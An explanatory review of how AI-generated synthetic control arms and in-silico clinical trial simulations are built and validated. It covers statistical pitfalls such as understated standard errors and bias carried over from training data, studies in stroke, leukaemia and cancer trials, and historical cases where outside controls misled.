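# Validating AI-generated synthetic control arms and in-silico trial simulations

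## What are synthetic control arms and in-silico trials?

A clinical trial compares people who receive a treatment with a control arm of people who do not. A synthetic control arm is any comparison group that the trial did not recruit and randomise. It can consist of real patients from a registry or an earlier trial, AI-generated patient records, or a model's predictions of how the treated patients would have fared without the treatment. In an in-silico trial, simulated patients replace real ones, sometimes in every arm. *Artificial Clinic Intelligence (ACI)* traces proposals for such trials back to the 2000s. Software that learns from past patients' records and then generates new records is more recent.

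The vocabulary is unsettled. In medicine, a "synthetic control group" has usually meant a group of real patients from outside the trial, as *Synthetic Control Groups Don't Work*, an essay from the trial-modelling company Unlearn.AI, points out. The narrower term "external control arm" refers to a comparison group of real patients observed outside the trial, and "generated control arm" refers to one whose patient records come from an AI model.

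### What the control arm is for

A patient takes a drug for a year and gets worse. Perhaps without the drug the same patient would have got worse faster, but nobody can observe that year. Statisticians write Y(1) for a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and define the average effect as a difference of means:

effect = mean outcome if treated − mean outcome if not treated

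τ = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The treated patients supply the first mean, but the second has to come from other patients. Randomisation provides a fair comparison group. When chance alone decides who gets the drug, the two groups differ only by chance in age, severity, genes and every other characteristic, measured or not. Those differences tend to shrink as the trial grows, and the usual confidence interval allows for them.

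Patients from outside the trial may differ from the treated ones in ways that also affect the outcome, and these differences are called confounders. If the outside patients were sicker to begin with, they would have done worse anyway, and the drug would look more effective than it is. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for using outside data to supply the missing control-group mean. The treatment must be well defined, every sort of patient in the treated group must have counterparts in the outside data, and the data must record every confounder so that the analysis can adjust for it. Randomisation takes care of the last condition, but without it the condition is an assumption, often the strongest in the analysis, because nobody can inspect a variable that the dataset does not contain.

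An error in the control mean passes in full into the effect. Suppose that people with a lung disease lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year under present care, and that a new drug cuts the loss to 100. The true effect is 100 millilitres saved. Now take the controls from an old registry, from years when care was worse and patients lost 250. The estimate comes out at 150, and a drug that did nothing whatever would appear to save 50. With b for the error in the control mean (here −50), the arithmetic is:

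estimated effect = E[Y(1)] − (E[Y(0)] + b) = τ − b

Enrolling more treated patients does not help. It narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

All this assumes that the study has defined its estimand, the exact treatment effect it sets out to measure. The estimand specifies the population, the treatments, the outcome, the time point, and how to handle intervening events, such as a patient switching to another drug. In *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) put this step before any choice of data or algorithm, because many later faults arise when analysts confuse the question they set out to answer with one the available data can support.

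The choice of time zero, the moment from which a patient's follow-up counts, is a small detail that can cause large errors. In a randomised trial, time zero is normally the day of randomisation for both arms. A registry patient has no such day, so the analyst must pick one. If the analyst counts everyone's survival from diagnosis, but the treated patients joined the trial three months after theirs, the treated group starts with three months in which death was impossible ("immortal time"), because anyone who died in that period could not have joined. The registry patients have no such period, so the drug looks better than it is.

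### Kinds of substitute

External control arms are the oldest and simplest kind. BLAST, a trial of blinatumomab in a form of acute leukaemia, had a single arm and no controls of its own. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug with a retrospective cohort of earlier patients as the comparator. All the patients in such a comparison are real, but the two groups may not be alike.

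One example of a generated control arm comes from SORAML, a randomised phase 2 trial that added the drug sorafenib to standard chemotherapy for acute myeloid leukaemia. In *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence*, Eckardt, Bornhäuser and Middeke (2026) report that their group compared the trial's real sorafenib patients with AI-generated controls and reproduced the original result. In earlier work by the same group, *Mimicking clinical trials with synthetic acute myeloid leukemia patients*, Eckardt, Hahn and colleagues (2024) trained two generators on 1,606 patients from four trials, including SORAML. Median overall survival was 17.5 months among the real patients and 19.5 and 16.2 months in the two generated cohorts. Event-free survival matched much less closely, at 7.2 months among the real patients against 12.8 and 9.0. If the SORAML re-run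 used the same data, the generator had already been trained on the control patients it was replacing, which would make the re-run an easier test than a new trial.

The records in a generated cohort together resemble a population, but none corresponds to a particular person. A prognostic digital twin is a model's prediction of how a particular trial participant would fare under the control treatment, based on measurements taken at the start of the trial. It does not require a virtual body or a stream of sensor data. Bertolini and colleagues, who work at Unlearn.AI, which builds such twins, demonstrate them on past trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and Huntington's disease by comparing each treated patient with their own predicted course.

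Mechanistic virtual cohorts are built from equations that describe biology and chemistry. The MRCT Center (2026), a research and policy centre for clinical trials at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, gave a typical example in a webinar. A company has a model of how adults absorb, distribute and eliminate its drug. It changes the relevant physiological values to those of adolescents and children, and the model predicts the drug's concentration in their blood over time. The predictions help the company choose the starting dose for a paediatric trial.

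Whole-trial simulators predict the results of a trial's arms directly, such as the figure an arm would report on its main outcome, and need not generate individual patients. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, trained one on results posted to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. Koyun tested it on differences between treatment and comparator arms, drawn from a collection of 9,996 such differences in 7,207 trials.

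These methods can be applied to the same patients. In a webinar talk for the MRCT Center, the neurologist Chao-Yi Wu described building two comparators for the treated group in a completed trial of video conversations for 186 socially isolated people aged 75 and over. One comparator used matched historical patients and the other used a simulation. Largely the same people counted as responders under both comparators, with agreement of 0.92 on a general cognitive test and 0.87 on an animal-naming task. This is encouraging, but both comparators started from historical data, so a fault in that data could bias both results in the same direction.

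### How AI models produce patient records

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The first turns random numbers into patient records, and the second scores records as real or generated. Each adjusts to the other until the scores are little better than chance. The first network can then generate any number of records.

A variational autoencoder compresses each real patient record into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers. A decoder converts any such list into probabilities for age, sex, blood values and other variables. To create a new patient, the model draws a new list from the distribution and decodes it. *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints* (Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also generates the time of death or relapse, or the time at which follow-up stopped. This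 method starts from a real patient each time, so every generated record is a variation on a real one.

Language models predict text piece by piece, and can write out a table of patients row by row. They can also write a program that draws patients from stated distributions. Cytel's *A New Frontier in Real-World Evidence*, a vendor's account of its own experiments, favours the program as more reliable and transparent. A person can at least read the program's assumptions in its code. A language model that writes such a program acts as an AI modeller, meaning an AI system that chooses, writes or runs the simulation or analysis.

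No generator can create useful data about patients who are missing from its training set, which is a large part of why the control arm is the natural part of a trial to synthesize. Health systems, past trials and registries hold plenty of records of people on standard care, as Eckardt and colleagues note, but few or none of people on a new drug.

### Planning, supplementing and replacing

A model's influence on a trial's result depends on how the model is used. Suppose the model supplies a share w of the control mean and randomised controls supply the rest. Under simple pooling, an error of b in the model's estimate of the control mean produces an error of w times b in the estimated effect.

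In planning, w is zero. *SynthIPD* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs patient-level data from historical trials. Pooling the reconstructed controls gives an estimate of median survival without the new drug, which is then used to calculate the sample size. If the estimate is wrong, the trial will be too small, or larger and more expensive than necessary, but the comparison is still between randomised groups.

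Supplementing puts w somewhere in between. A trial might have 50 randomised controls and 100 simulated ones. Pooled as equals, they make w two thirds, and the 50-millilitre error of the lung example becomes an error of 33. The real controls also serve as a check, since a gap between them and the simulated patients is a warning, and the analysis can then give the simulated ones less weight. (A twin can help a randomised trial in another way, as a covariate in the analysis, which leaves the control mean to real patients.)

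Some researchers use generated patients when a trial recruits too few real ones. *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models* tested this on nine completed cancer trials. It removed the last 10% to 50% of patients, trained a generator on the rest, replaced the missing patients with generated ones and repeated the published analysis. A trial that is actually short of patients cannot run this check, because it has no real data for the missing patients. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) objects that standard statistical tests are not guaranteed to be valid once the dataset includes generated patients. The tests treat each record as a new observation, but generated records are derived from existing ones.

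Replacing all the controls sets w to one, so the result includes the whole of b, and no randomised patients remain to check it against. *Synthetic data as external control arms in scarce single-arm clinical trials* tested this approach by comparing a generated chemotherapy arm with real patients on the cancer drug pembrolizumab. With the two better generators, the survival curves of real and generated controls stayed close for about 25 months and then tended to diverge.

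Yang and colleagues rank the applications in much the same order. They consider twin-based covariate adjustment within randomised trials credible today, along with carefully pre-specified trials that add outside data to randomised controls. They class the full replacement of controls with twins or synthetic cohorts in high-stakes settings as limited or unproven.

The same model can be used for different purposes. In the MRCT Center's example, the paediatric trial follows the simulation and determines the final dose for children. The company also wants to use the model to write dosing advice for adults who take certain other medicines. This second use relies more heavily on the model, because the company would not run further clinical studies of those combinations.

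### Why sponsors want them

Demand for these methods comes mostly from a shortage of patients. Rare disease trials have always had too few, and cancer trials increasingly do too, as genetic testing splits each cancer into subgroups with their own targeted drugs. Eckardt and colleagues describe trials that "cannibalize" each other, because a patient in one trial's control arm is unavailable for another's experimental arm. Recruitment slows, so the standard treatment may change before a trial ends. Failure to recruit is already among the main reasons cancer trials fail.

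The other difficulty is assigning patients to placebo. Few people with a serious illness join a trial hoping to receive a placebo, and once an effective drug exists, withholding it is hard to justify. The MRCT Center's speakers cited Alzheimer's disease as the current example, now that lecanemab and donanemab are approved.

On 22 October 2026 the German drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim (2026) announced a partnership with Microsoft to develop digital patient twins. *Boehringer & Microsoft* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the work begins with lung health and will explore both control arms made entirely from existing patient data and hybrids that combine such data with conventional controls. The aim for now is to find out whether the approach is feasible. Boehringer's chief medical officer says in McKinsey's *Lykke Hinsch Gylvin on the cutting edge of clinical trial design* that several of the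 company's studies already use digital twins, partly to keep placebo arms small. Move the Needle's *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026) warns that if standard care has improved since the historical patients were treated, forecasts based on them will make the new drug look better than it is.

### Verification, validation and specification error

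Verification means checking that a model's code, equations and calculations correctly do what the plan specified. Validation means checking the model's output against data and knowledge of the real world. A verified model can still fail validation, for example if it solves its equations perfectly but the equations describe the disease badly. A model is validated only for a particular context of use, which is its stated role and scope in answering one question.

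A specification error is a fault in what a model or analysis was set up to compute. The code runs and the output can look reasonable. The choice of time zero described earlier is one example. Suppose the plan is to count survival from diagnosis. The program does so and passes verification. The analyst then validates the generated controls against registry patients kept back from training, whose survival is also counted from diagnosis, and the curves match. The treated patients still have their three months of immortal time, so the drug looks better than it is.

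## Why can realistic simulated patients give the wrong treatment effect?

Developers usually judge a generator by how closely its simulated patients resemble real ones. A control arm only has to supply the mean outcome that the treated patients would have had without the drug, and a fair measure of that mean's uncertainty. A generator can produce convincing patients and still fail at this, because it may reproduce the oddities of the sample it was trained on, and analysts may count its simulated patients as additional real ones. The usual quality scores do not measure the treatment effect.

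### Counting copies as patients

A hypothetical trial has 100 treated patients and 50 randomised controls. The outcome is a score with a standard deviation of 1, and the drug's true effect is zero. The sponsor trains a generator on the 50 controls, uses it to simulate 450 more, and analyses the result as a trial of 100 treated patients and 500 controls.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. The variance of a group's mean is the squared standard deviation divided by the number of patients, and for a difference between two independent groups the variances add up. Standard software therefore computes:

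naive standard error = √(1/100 + 1/500) = √0.012 ≈ 0.110

The term 1/500 assumes 500 separate people. Suppose that the generator does its job perfectly and reproduces the exact distribution of outcomes among the 50. The generated patients' average then centres on the average of those 50, and not on the average of everyone with the disease. If the 50 happened to be a little healthier than usual, so are the other 450. The mean of all 500 is the mean of the 50 plus some noise from drawing the new records, and the variance has three parts:

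- treated patients: 1/100 = 0.01
- luck in who the 50 real controls were: 1/50 = 0.02
- noise from drawing the generated records: (450/500)² × 1/450 = 0.0018

true standard error = √(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.0018) = √0.0318 ≈ 0.178

A result is significant at the 5% level when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With the naive standard error, that threshold is 1.96 × 0.110 ≈ 0.215, which is only about 1.2 true standard errors (0.215 / 0.178). If the estimate is normally distributed, about 23% of trials of a useless drug would give a significant result.

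If the sponsor had discarded the 450 generated patients, the standard error would have been √(0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 0.173. Including them made the estimate slightly worse but made it look much more precise. Generating more patients reduces the random error from the generation step, but not the sampling error from the 50 real patients. With an unlimited number of generated patients, the naive standard error falls to 0.100, the true one is still 0.173, and the false-positive rate rises to 26%.

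*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* formally requires, for this use of generated data, that adding them reduce the expected squared error of the estimate. In the example, the error rises from 0.0300 to 0.0318. A generator can do better if it builds in a correct assumption, such as the shape of a survival curve. But then the gain comes from the assumption, and an analyst could get the same gain by fitting that curve directly to the 50 real patients.

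### Copying the training sample's biases

The 50 controls in the example were a fair sample that was unusual only by chance, but data from outside the trial can differ systematically from the trial's patients. Suppose the generator learns instead from a very large old registry whose patients did 0.2 standard deviations worse than today's controls would. The registry is large enough to make its sampling error negligible, so the naive standard error of 0.110 is now about right. But generated patients make up nine tenths of the control arm, so the estimate is too favourable by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average. With this bias, a nominal 5% test finds an effect in about 38% of trials of a useless drug.

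The two errors affect the false-positive rate differently as trials grow. If every group in the original example were ten times larger, the rate would stay at 23%, since the naive and true standard errors shrink together. With the registry's bias, the same increase would make the rate approach 100%, because the standard errors shrink but the bias does not.

Outside data do bring new information, though, and a small bias can be a price worth paying. With b for the registry's bias, the expected squared error is:

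0.012 + (0.9 × b)²

Without the generated patients it is 0.030, so the registry helps as long as b is below about 0.15, but the sponsor would have difficulty finding out whether it is. The only check within the trial is to compare the 50 real controls with the 450 generated ones. The standard error of that difference is √(1/50 + 1/450), also about 0.15, so a bias large enough to make the estimate worse would often be mistaken for chance.

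The bias can run in either direction. According to *Exploring synthetic controls in rare diseases*, a proof of concept in spinal cord injury, a shift between the training data and the trial's patients can increase both false positives and false negatives. Its own test case was favourable because the trial took place within the same clinical network that supplied the training data. In leukaemia, Eckardt and colleagues note that their training patients all had intensive chemotherapy and were mostly of Central European background, so their generated patients may not represent people on less intensive treatment or from other populations.

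### What fidelity metrics measure

A fidelity metric measures how closely generated records resemble the model's training records. Most compare one column at a time, such as the spread of ages in the two datasets, and some also compare correlations between pairs of columns. A program that copied each of the 50 training records nine times would get a perfect score.

Averaging scores over columns also dilutes errors in the outcome, the column that matters most. Suppose a table has 20 columns, and each is scored as one minus the largest gap between the real and generated cumulative distributions. If 19 columns match exactly but the generated patients' outcomes are 0.2 standard deviations worse than they should be, the largest gap in the outcome column is 0.08. That column scores 0.92, and the table averages 0.996. In the registry example, an error of that size was enough to produce false positives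 in 38% of trials.

Synthetic controls can match the real controls' distribution in every column and still give the wrong treatment effect. Suppose that each extra point of disease severity lowers a patient's score by 10, that the controls average 50, and that the treated patients are one point more severe on average. If the drug does nothing, the treated patients average 40. An analyst who adjusts for severity uses the controls to predict what these patients would have scored without the drug, also gets 40, and correctly finds no effect. But if the generator weakens the link between severity and score, so that each point of severity lowers the score by only 5, the prediction becomes 45 and the drug appears harmful. A metric that compares pairs of columns would register the weaker link, but only as one of the 190 pairs in a 20-column dataset.

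Yang and colleagues point out that generated data can resemble real data and be good for training a prediction model without preserving the real data's causal structure. A generated cohort can match the real one on each variable separately and still lose the pattern of confounding, or the tendency of sicker patients to drop out of follow-up early.

### Two stroke trials with generated controls

Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Virtual-Control-Augmented Trials for Reproducing Treatment Effects from Original RCTs*) tested whether trials augmented with virtual controls could reproduce the treatment effects from two completed trials in acute ischaemic stroke. The International Stroke Trial (IST) tested aspirin and heparin in 19,435 patients, and its successor IST3 tested a clot-dissolving drug in 3,035. The outcome was death or dependency on others. Neither original result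 was statistically significant.

The team pretended that recruitment of controls had stopped early, while keeping the whole treated arm. In IST they kept the first 1,000 or 5,000 controls, about 10% or 50% of the arm, and in IST3 the first 380 or 760, about 25% or 50%. They trained two generators on these patients, a generative adversarial network called CTGAN and a variational autoencoder called TVAE, and filled the rest of the control arm with generated patients. For each setting they chose the model configuration with the best fidelity score. They then generated 999 completed trials from each model and averaged the estimated risk differences:

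| Trial and generator | Original trial | Smaller training set | Half the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST, CTGAN | −0.012 | 0.004 | −0.020 |
| IST, TVAE | −0.012 | −0.003 | −0.028 |
| IST3, CTGAN | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| IST3, TVAE | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

The margin on each estimate is 1.4 percentage points in IST and 3.4 in IST3. The paper labels these margins standard errors, but given the size of the arms they match the half-width of a 95% interval. When the control arm was completed from 10% of the IST controls, CTGAN reversed the sign of the effect. With 50%, both generators turned a non-significant difference of 1.2 percentage points into a significant one of 2.0 or 2.8. A single completed trial, which is what a sponsor might analyse, gave similar figures in IST. In IST3 the single runs varied more, from 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, and the highest would have counted as significant.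 The paper reports that every trial completed from half the controls reached significance, but its estimates support this only for IST.

The order of recruitment may explain part of this. New centres open during a trial and the mix of patients shifts, so the first controls may differ from later ones. To remove that influence, Fernandes and colleagues drew 1,000 training sets at random from the full control arm, trained a new model on each, and repeated the whole procedure. The highest rates came from TVAE with 1,000 IST controls: 64% of the estimates were significant, in one direction or the other, and 22% had confidence intervals that did not overlap the original trial's. With 5,000 controls, the share with non-overlapping intervals fell to about 2%, but 56% of the estimates were still significant. In IST3, with half the controls, 5% were significant under CTGAN and 9% under TVAE.

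The augmented trials' estimates rose and fell with the estimates from the training sets alone, as expected if a generator mostly reproduces its sample's average. The generators also added errors of their own. The observed errors were 0.018 for CTGAN and 0.022 for TVAE, but chance in the selection of 1,000 controls can account for a typical error of at most about 0.015, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 0.25.

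The 64% is not a false-positive rate, because the true effect is not known to be zero and every run used the same treated patients. Fernandes and colleagues also note that trials tend to be only just large enough for their purpose, so the edge of the interval is close to zero and a small change in the estimate can make it significant. They studied only two trials, and resampling within a trial does not fully reproduce the error to expect elsewhere. The original investigators had not planned for generated patients or tried to keep recruitment uniform over time. The finding also applies only to general-purpose generators that learn from the trial's own controls. Some newer methods use health records or a language model's general knowledge, but nobody had yet tested them for completing a control arm.

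### More favourable results in cancer

*Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models* reached a much more optimistic conclusion. It reports ten analyses of nine completed trials, mostly in breast cancer, with 50 to 7,576 participants each. The researchers removed patients from every arm, not only the controls, and compared four kinds of generator with the bootstrap, which redraws real patients at random. The best generator used decision trees to create one variable at a time, each depending on those before it. With up to 40% of the patients removed, its estimates always fell within the original trial's 95% interval. They also matched the original result's direction and statistical significance in 88% to 100% of the analyses, depending on how many patients were removed.

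The method assumes that the treatment effect doesn't change steadily during recruitment, since early patients would then be a poor guide to later ones. The researchers also tested this assumption and found no significant trend in any of the seven analyses where they could check for one.

The same paper also reports results for the shortened trials with nothing added, and these make the scores look less impressive. With 20% of the patients removed, eight of nine analyses reached the same decision as the full trial, and with 50% removed, seven of nine did. All of those estimates fell within the original interval. The bootstrap, which cannot create a new kind of patient, agreed with the original decision in 78% to 89% of cases. Only one of the nine full analyses had found a significant effect, and a finding of no effect is easy to repeat with fewer patients. The one significant effect came from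 a trial of the drug olanzapine with 218 participants, where the decision trees preserved significance with up to 40% of the patients missing and the bootstrap with up to 30%.

Whether that counts as a rescue depends on the standard errors. The researchers produced ten generated datasets for each case and combined the results with rules that allow for variation between datasets, so they did not treat generated patients quite as real ones. Such rules usually add a tenth of the variance between the ten estimates to the average of the ten variances. In the worked example of 50 real and 450 generated controls, this raises the naive standard error only from 0.1095 to 0.1104, against a true value of 0.174. All ten datasets come from one generator trained on one sample, so the differences between them do not include chance variation in who was sampled. For a trial with 40% of both arms generated,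 the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 13%, well above 5%, but nine trials are far too few to show the difference.

The paper lists other limits. Trials that recruit too few patients may differ from trials that finished. In surgery, treatment effects may change as surgeons gain experience, and side effects are often too rare for a generator to learn. The deep-learning generators did worse than the decision trees, possibly because nobody tuned them, but fidelity scores were high for every generator, so the scores were little help in choosing between them.

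Eckardt and colleagues instead tested whether generated patients with acute myeloid leukaemia resemble real ones, and found that they did in many respects. Complete remission followed the first treatment in 70.7% of the real patients and in 73.7% and 69.1% of the two generated cohorts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the generated cohorts scored 0.95 and 0.97 for covering the range of each variable, but only 0.75 and 0.74 for preserving correlations. Known risk markers, such as particular mutations, were associated with outcome in the same direction in the generated and real data.

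The generated cohorts matched real patients least well on event-free survival, as the medians in the previous section showed. Both still scored high on the metric for agreement between survival curves, at 0.94 and 0.96. But real patients had relapses, treatment failures or deaths at 1.36 times the rate of one generated cohort and about 1.15 times that of the other. If either cohort had served as the control arm for a drug with no effect, the drug would have looked harmful. Eckardt and colleagues attribute the gap to tuning the models for remission and overall survival but not for event-free survival. When they had tried to model event-free survival directly, it was longer than overall survival in some generated patients, which is impossible.

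The 2024 work compared whole cohorts and did not estimate a treatment effect. The group's later re-run of the SORAML trial, with generated controls, did estimate one. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from a single trial in which sorafenib had not changed remission or overall survival, so the re-run only had to show no difference on those outcomes to match the original.

### False positives in survival analysis

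To measure a false-positive rate directly, researchers need many trials in which they know the drug does nothing. Chassat and colleagues simulated 100 trials for each setting, with 300 patients per arm, and varied the true treatment effect from zero upwards. They trained generators on a third, two thirds or all of the controls, produced control arms of 300 patients, and compared survival using the log-rank test, the standard test for a difference between survival curves. False-positive rates were too high for every generator, including their own, which had the best fidelity scores on simulated trials and on four real phase 3 trials in cancer and HIV. The power to detect real effects was also often far from its theoretical value.

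Some of this would happen even with a flawless generator. For a comparison of means, replacing 300 controls with 300 patients generated from their data raises the false-positive rate of a 5% test to about 11%. If the generator was trained on only 100 controls, the rate is about 22%.

As a remedy, Chassat and colleagues generated 200 control arms for each trial and kept the one whose survival was closest to that of the training controls. When patients' dropout was unrelated to their characteristics, arms generated from as few as 100 controls gave roughly the power expected from 300. When dropout and survival both depended on those characteristics, the gain in power shrank or disappeared. False positives remained somewhat too frequent, especially when the generated arm was much larger than the set of controls used to train the generator. Part of the extra power may come from this excess, because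 a test that finds effects too often will also detect more of the real ones.

A sponsor or academic group could also pick the generated control arm that gives the result it wants, as Eckardt and colleagues warn in their 2026 article. In the worked example, estimates from different sets of 450 generated patients vary with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so picking the most favourable of 200 sets typically adds about 0.12 to the apparent benefit. It also raises the chance that a useless drug looks significantly beneficial from about 11% to nearly 30%, even though all 200 sets could have excellent fidelity. Eckardt and colleagues propose that an independent party should generate the controls and withhold them until the treated arm's data are complete.

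### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different things. The leukaemia work measured resemblance to real patients, the cancer-trial work measured agreement with published conclusions, Fernandes and colleagues compared effect estimates, and Chassat and colleagues counted errors against a known truth. A generator that faithfully repeats its training sample does well on resemblance. It also does fairly well on agreement when most of the original patients are still in the data and most of the original findings were null, but it does badly on error rates.

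The risk of bias also depends on which arms are shortened. When researchers shorten both arms and generate patients for both, the comparison still rests on people randomised during the same period. If later patients are sicker, both arms exclude them equally, so the estimate is biased only if the treatment effect changes. Fernandes and colleagues shortened only the control arm. This compared the first controls with treated patients from the whole recruitment period, so any change in patients or care over that time became part of the estimated effect. A trial that plans to replace some or all of its controls has the same problem, so the stroke results are the closer guide to it.

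Differences in trial size also widened the gap between the favourable and unfavourable results. IST was so large that an error of one percentage point could change whether its result was significant. Several of the cancer trials were small, with confidence intervals wide enough to contain almost any plausible estimate. The favourable and unfavourable results are therefore compatible, and the favourable ones do not show that generated patients add information.

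A sponsor with an unfinished trial cannot learn whether the method is accurate by trying it, so *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* recommends an analysis that stays valid when the model is wrong. Such methods exist for some kinds of estimate and use real patients' outcomes to correct the model's predictions. Their theory is still at an early stage for control arms made up entirely of generated patients.

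## When have controls from outside a trial misled, and when have they held up?

A generated control arm carries over the faults in the real patient data its generator was trained on, so it can hardly be more trustworthy than a good external control arm. Doctors have compared new treatments with patients from outside the trial for decades. Randomised trials later contradicted some of these comparisons. Regulators have refused some applications because they did not trust the comparison, which leaves open whether the drug works. They have accepted other comparisons, but an approval does not prove that the comparison was right.

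### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the 1980s and 1990s, oncologists gave women with high-risk or advanced breast cancer doses of chemotherapy strong enough to destroy their bone marrow, then restored it with cells taken from each woman beforehand. Ordinary doses shrank tumours, and oncologists hoped that much larger doses would eradicate them.

Early results of high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer looked excellent. *High-dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow support as consolidation after standard-dose adjuvant therapy for high-risk primary breast cancer* (Peters, Ross and colleagues, 1993) reported on 85 women whose cancer had reached ten or more lymph nodes. An estimated 72% were alive and free of relapse at two and a half years, compared with 38% to 52% of similar women in three trials of ordinary chemotherapy.

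Many insurers called the treatment experimental and would not pay for it, and patients sued. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against an insurer that had refused one woman a transplant. As coverage spread, women had less reason to join a trial that might assign them to ordinary chemotherapy, so the randomised trials recruited slowly. In *False Hope* (2007), Rettig, Jacobson and colleagues estimate that between 23,000 and 40,000 American women had the treatment.

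Doctors offered transplants to women fit enough to survive them, and those women would have lived longer than other patients even without a transplant. Rahman, Frye and colleagues measured the difference in *Impact of selection process on response rate and long-term survival of potential high-dose chemotherapy candidates* (1997). They reviewed 1,581 women with metastatic breast cancer who had all received ordinary chemotherapy, and identified the 645 who would have met the usual conditions for a transplant. Median survival was 30 months in that group and 17 months among the rest. After five years, 21% of the eligible women were alive, compared with 6% of the others. A comparison of transplanted women with women who did not meet the conditions could therefore have shown a 13-month benefit even if the transplant did nothing. The false benefit would have been smaller in a comparison with all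 earlier patients, since that group included women who met the conditions.

The randomised trials found no survival benefit. *Conventional-dose chemotherapy compared with high-dose chemotherapy plus autologous hematopoietic stem-cell transplantation for metastatic breast cancer* (Stadtmauer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2000) reported three-year survival of 32% with the transplant and 38% without it. Peters, Rosner and colleagues (2005) randomised 785 women with ten or more affected nodes, like the patients in the 1993 study, to high or intermediate doses of the same drugs. Five-year survival was 71% in both groups, and the high-dose treatment killed 33 women.

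In that trial, 58% of the control group were free of relapse after five years. A smaller share of the historical controls used in 1993 were free of relapse after only half that time. The randomised controls received more intensive chemotherapy, which may explain part of the gap, but the 1993 comparison had clearly used too low a benchmark.

Berry, Ueno and colleagues (2011), in *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous stem-cell support as adjuvant therapy in breast cancer*, pooled 15 randomised trials with 6,210 women and found that the treatment lowered the rate of relapse or death by 13%. The hazard ratio for survival was 0.94 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.02). The South African oncologist Werner Bezwoda had reported large benefits in randomised trials, but auditors found in 2000 that he had misrepresented his data.

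### Historical and randomised controls for the same treatments

Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982), in *Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials*, searched the literature and found six treatments that researchers had tested with both historical and randomised controls. These included coronary bypass surgery, anticoagulants after a heart attack and the hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. The treatment appeared better than the alternative in 44 of 56 trials with historical controls (79%), but in only 10 of 50 randomised trials (20%).

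Treated patients fared about equally well in both kinds of trial, but controls did worse in the historical comparisons, which accounted for most of the disagreement. Where the data allowed, Sacks and colleagues adjusted for known differences between the groups, and this barely changed the results. They also warned that many randomised trials had been too small to detect a worthwhile benefit, so some of the 40 negative ones may have been wrong. Analysts in 1982 also had few patient characteristics to adjust for and cruder methods than those available now.

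Results for a recent gene therapy suggest that external controls can still mislead despite better data and methods. Delandistrogene moxeparvovec is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. In the open-label ENDEAVOR study, Zaidman and colleagues (2023) compared 20 treated boys aged four to seven with outside patients weighted to resemble them. After a year, the treated boys were 3.2 points ahead on a 34-point scale of motor function. *AAV gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Mendell, Muntoni and colleagues, 2025) then reported the randomised trial of 125 boys of the same ages, in which the difference from placebo was 0.65 points (95% interval −0.45 to 1.74). The trial does not rule out a modest effect, and some secondary measures favoured the drug, but the interval excludes the 3.2-point difference found in the external comparison.

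### How often database studies match trials

The best estimate of how often outside data mislead comes from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project to repeat completed trials with insurance records. Famous failures are weak evidence of that frequency. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) report on 32 trials. For each trial they wrote a protocol, found patients in three US claims databases who had started one of the two treatments, and matched the groups on measured characteristics.

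Across the 32 pairs, the correlation between trial and database estimates was 0.82. The two estimates agreed on statistical significance and direction in 75% of the pairs, and the database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66%. Two randomised trials of the same drug also differ by chance, so perfect agreement isn't the right standard. If both studies are unbiased and equally large, the second estimate should fall within the first's 95% interval 83% of the time.

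The team then split the sample in half. In the 16 pairs where the database study could closely follow the trial's design, the correlation was 0.93 and 94% agreed on statistical significance. In the other 16, the figures were 0.53 and 56%. The team made this split after the results were known, so the results could have influenced it. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2024) examined the pattern more formally in *Design differences and variation in results between randomised trials and non-randomised emulations*, and traced most of the excess disagreement to three features. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where claims data do not record individual drugs. Some made patients stop an existing medicine on entry, which doctors rarely do in practice. And some tested drugs that took longer to work than many ordinary patients stayed on them.

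All three mean that the database study estimated a different effect from the trial's, for different patients or a different use of the drug. A close emulation does better because it estimates the same effect as the trial. Analysts can often tell before any results are known that the data will not allow a close emulation.

RCT-DUPLICATE was an easier test than an external control arm has to pass. Its treated and untreated patients came from the same databases, so the same clinics and billing systems recorded both groups over the same years. An external control arm compares trial patients, whom staff recruit, examine and follow up, with people who received none of that attention. Wang and colleagues also chose trials that claims data might plausibly reproduce.

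A more direct test replaces the control arm of a finished randomised trial with patients from outside it. Carrigan, Whipple and colleagues (2020) did this with patients from US oncology records in *Using Electronic Health Records to Derive Control Arms for Early Phase Single-Arm Lung Cancer Trials*. The hazard ratios for survival were similar to the trials' original ones in 10 of 11 comparisons. Survival is the easiest outcome to compare, because death is defined the same way in a trial and in a clinic.

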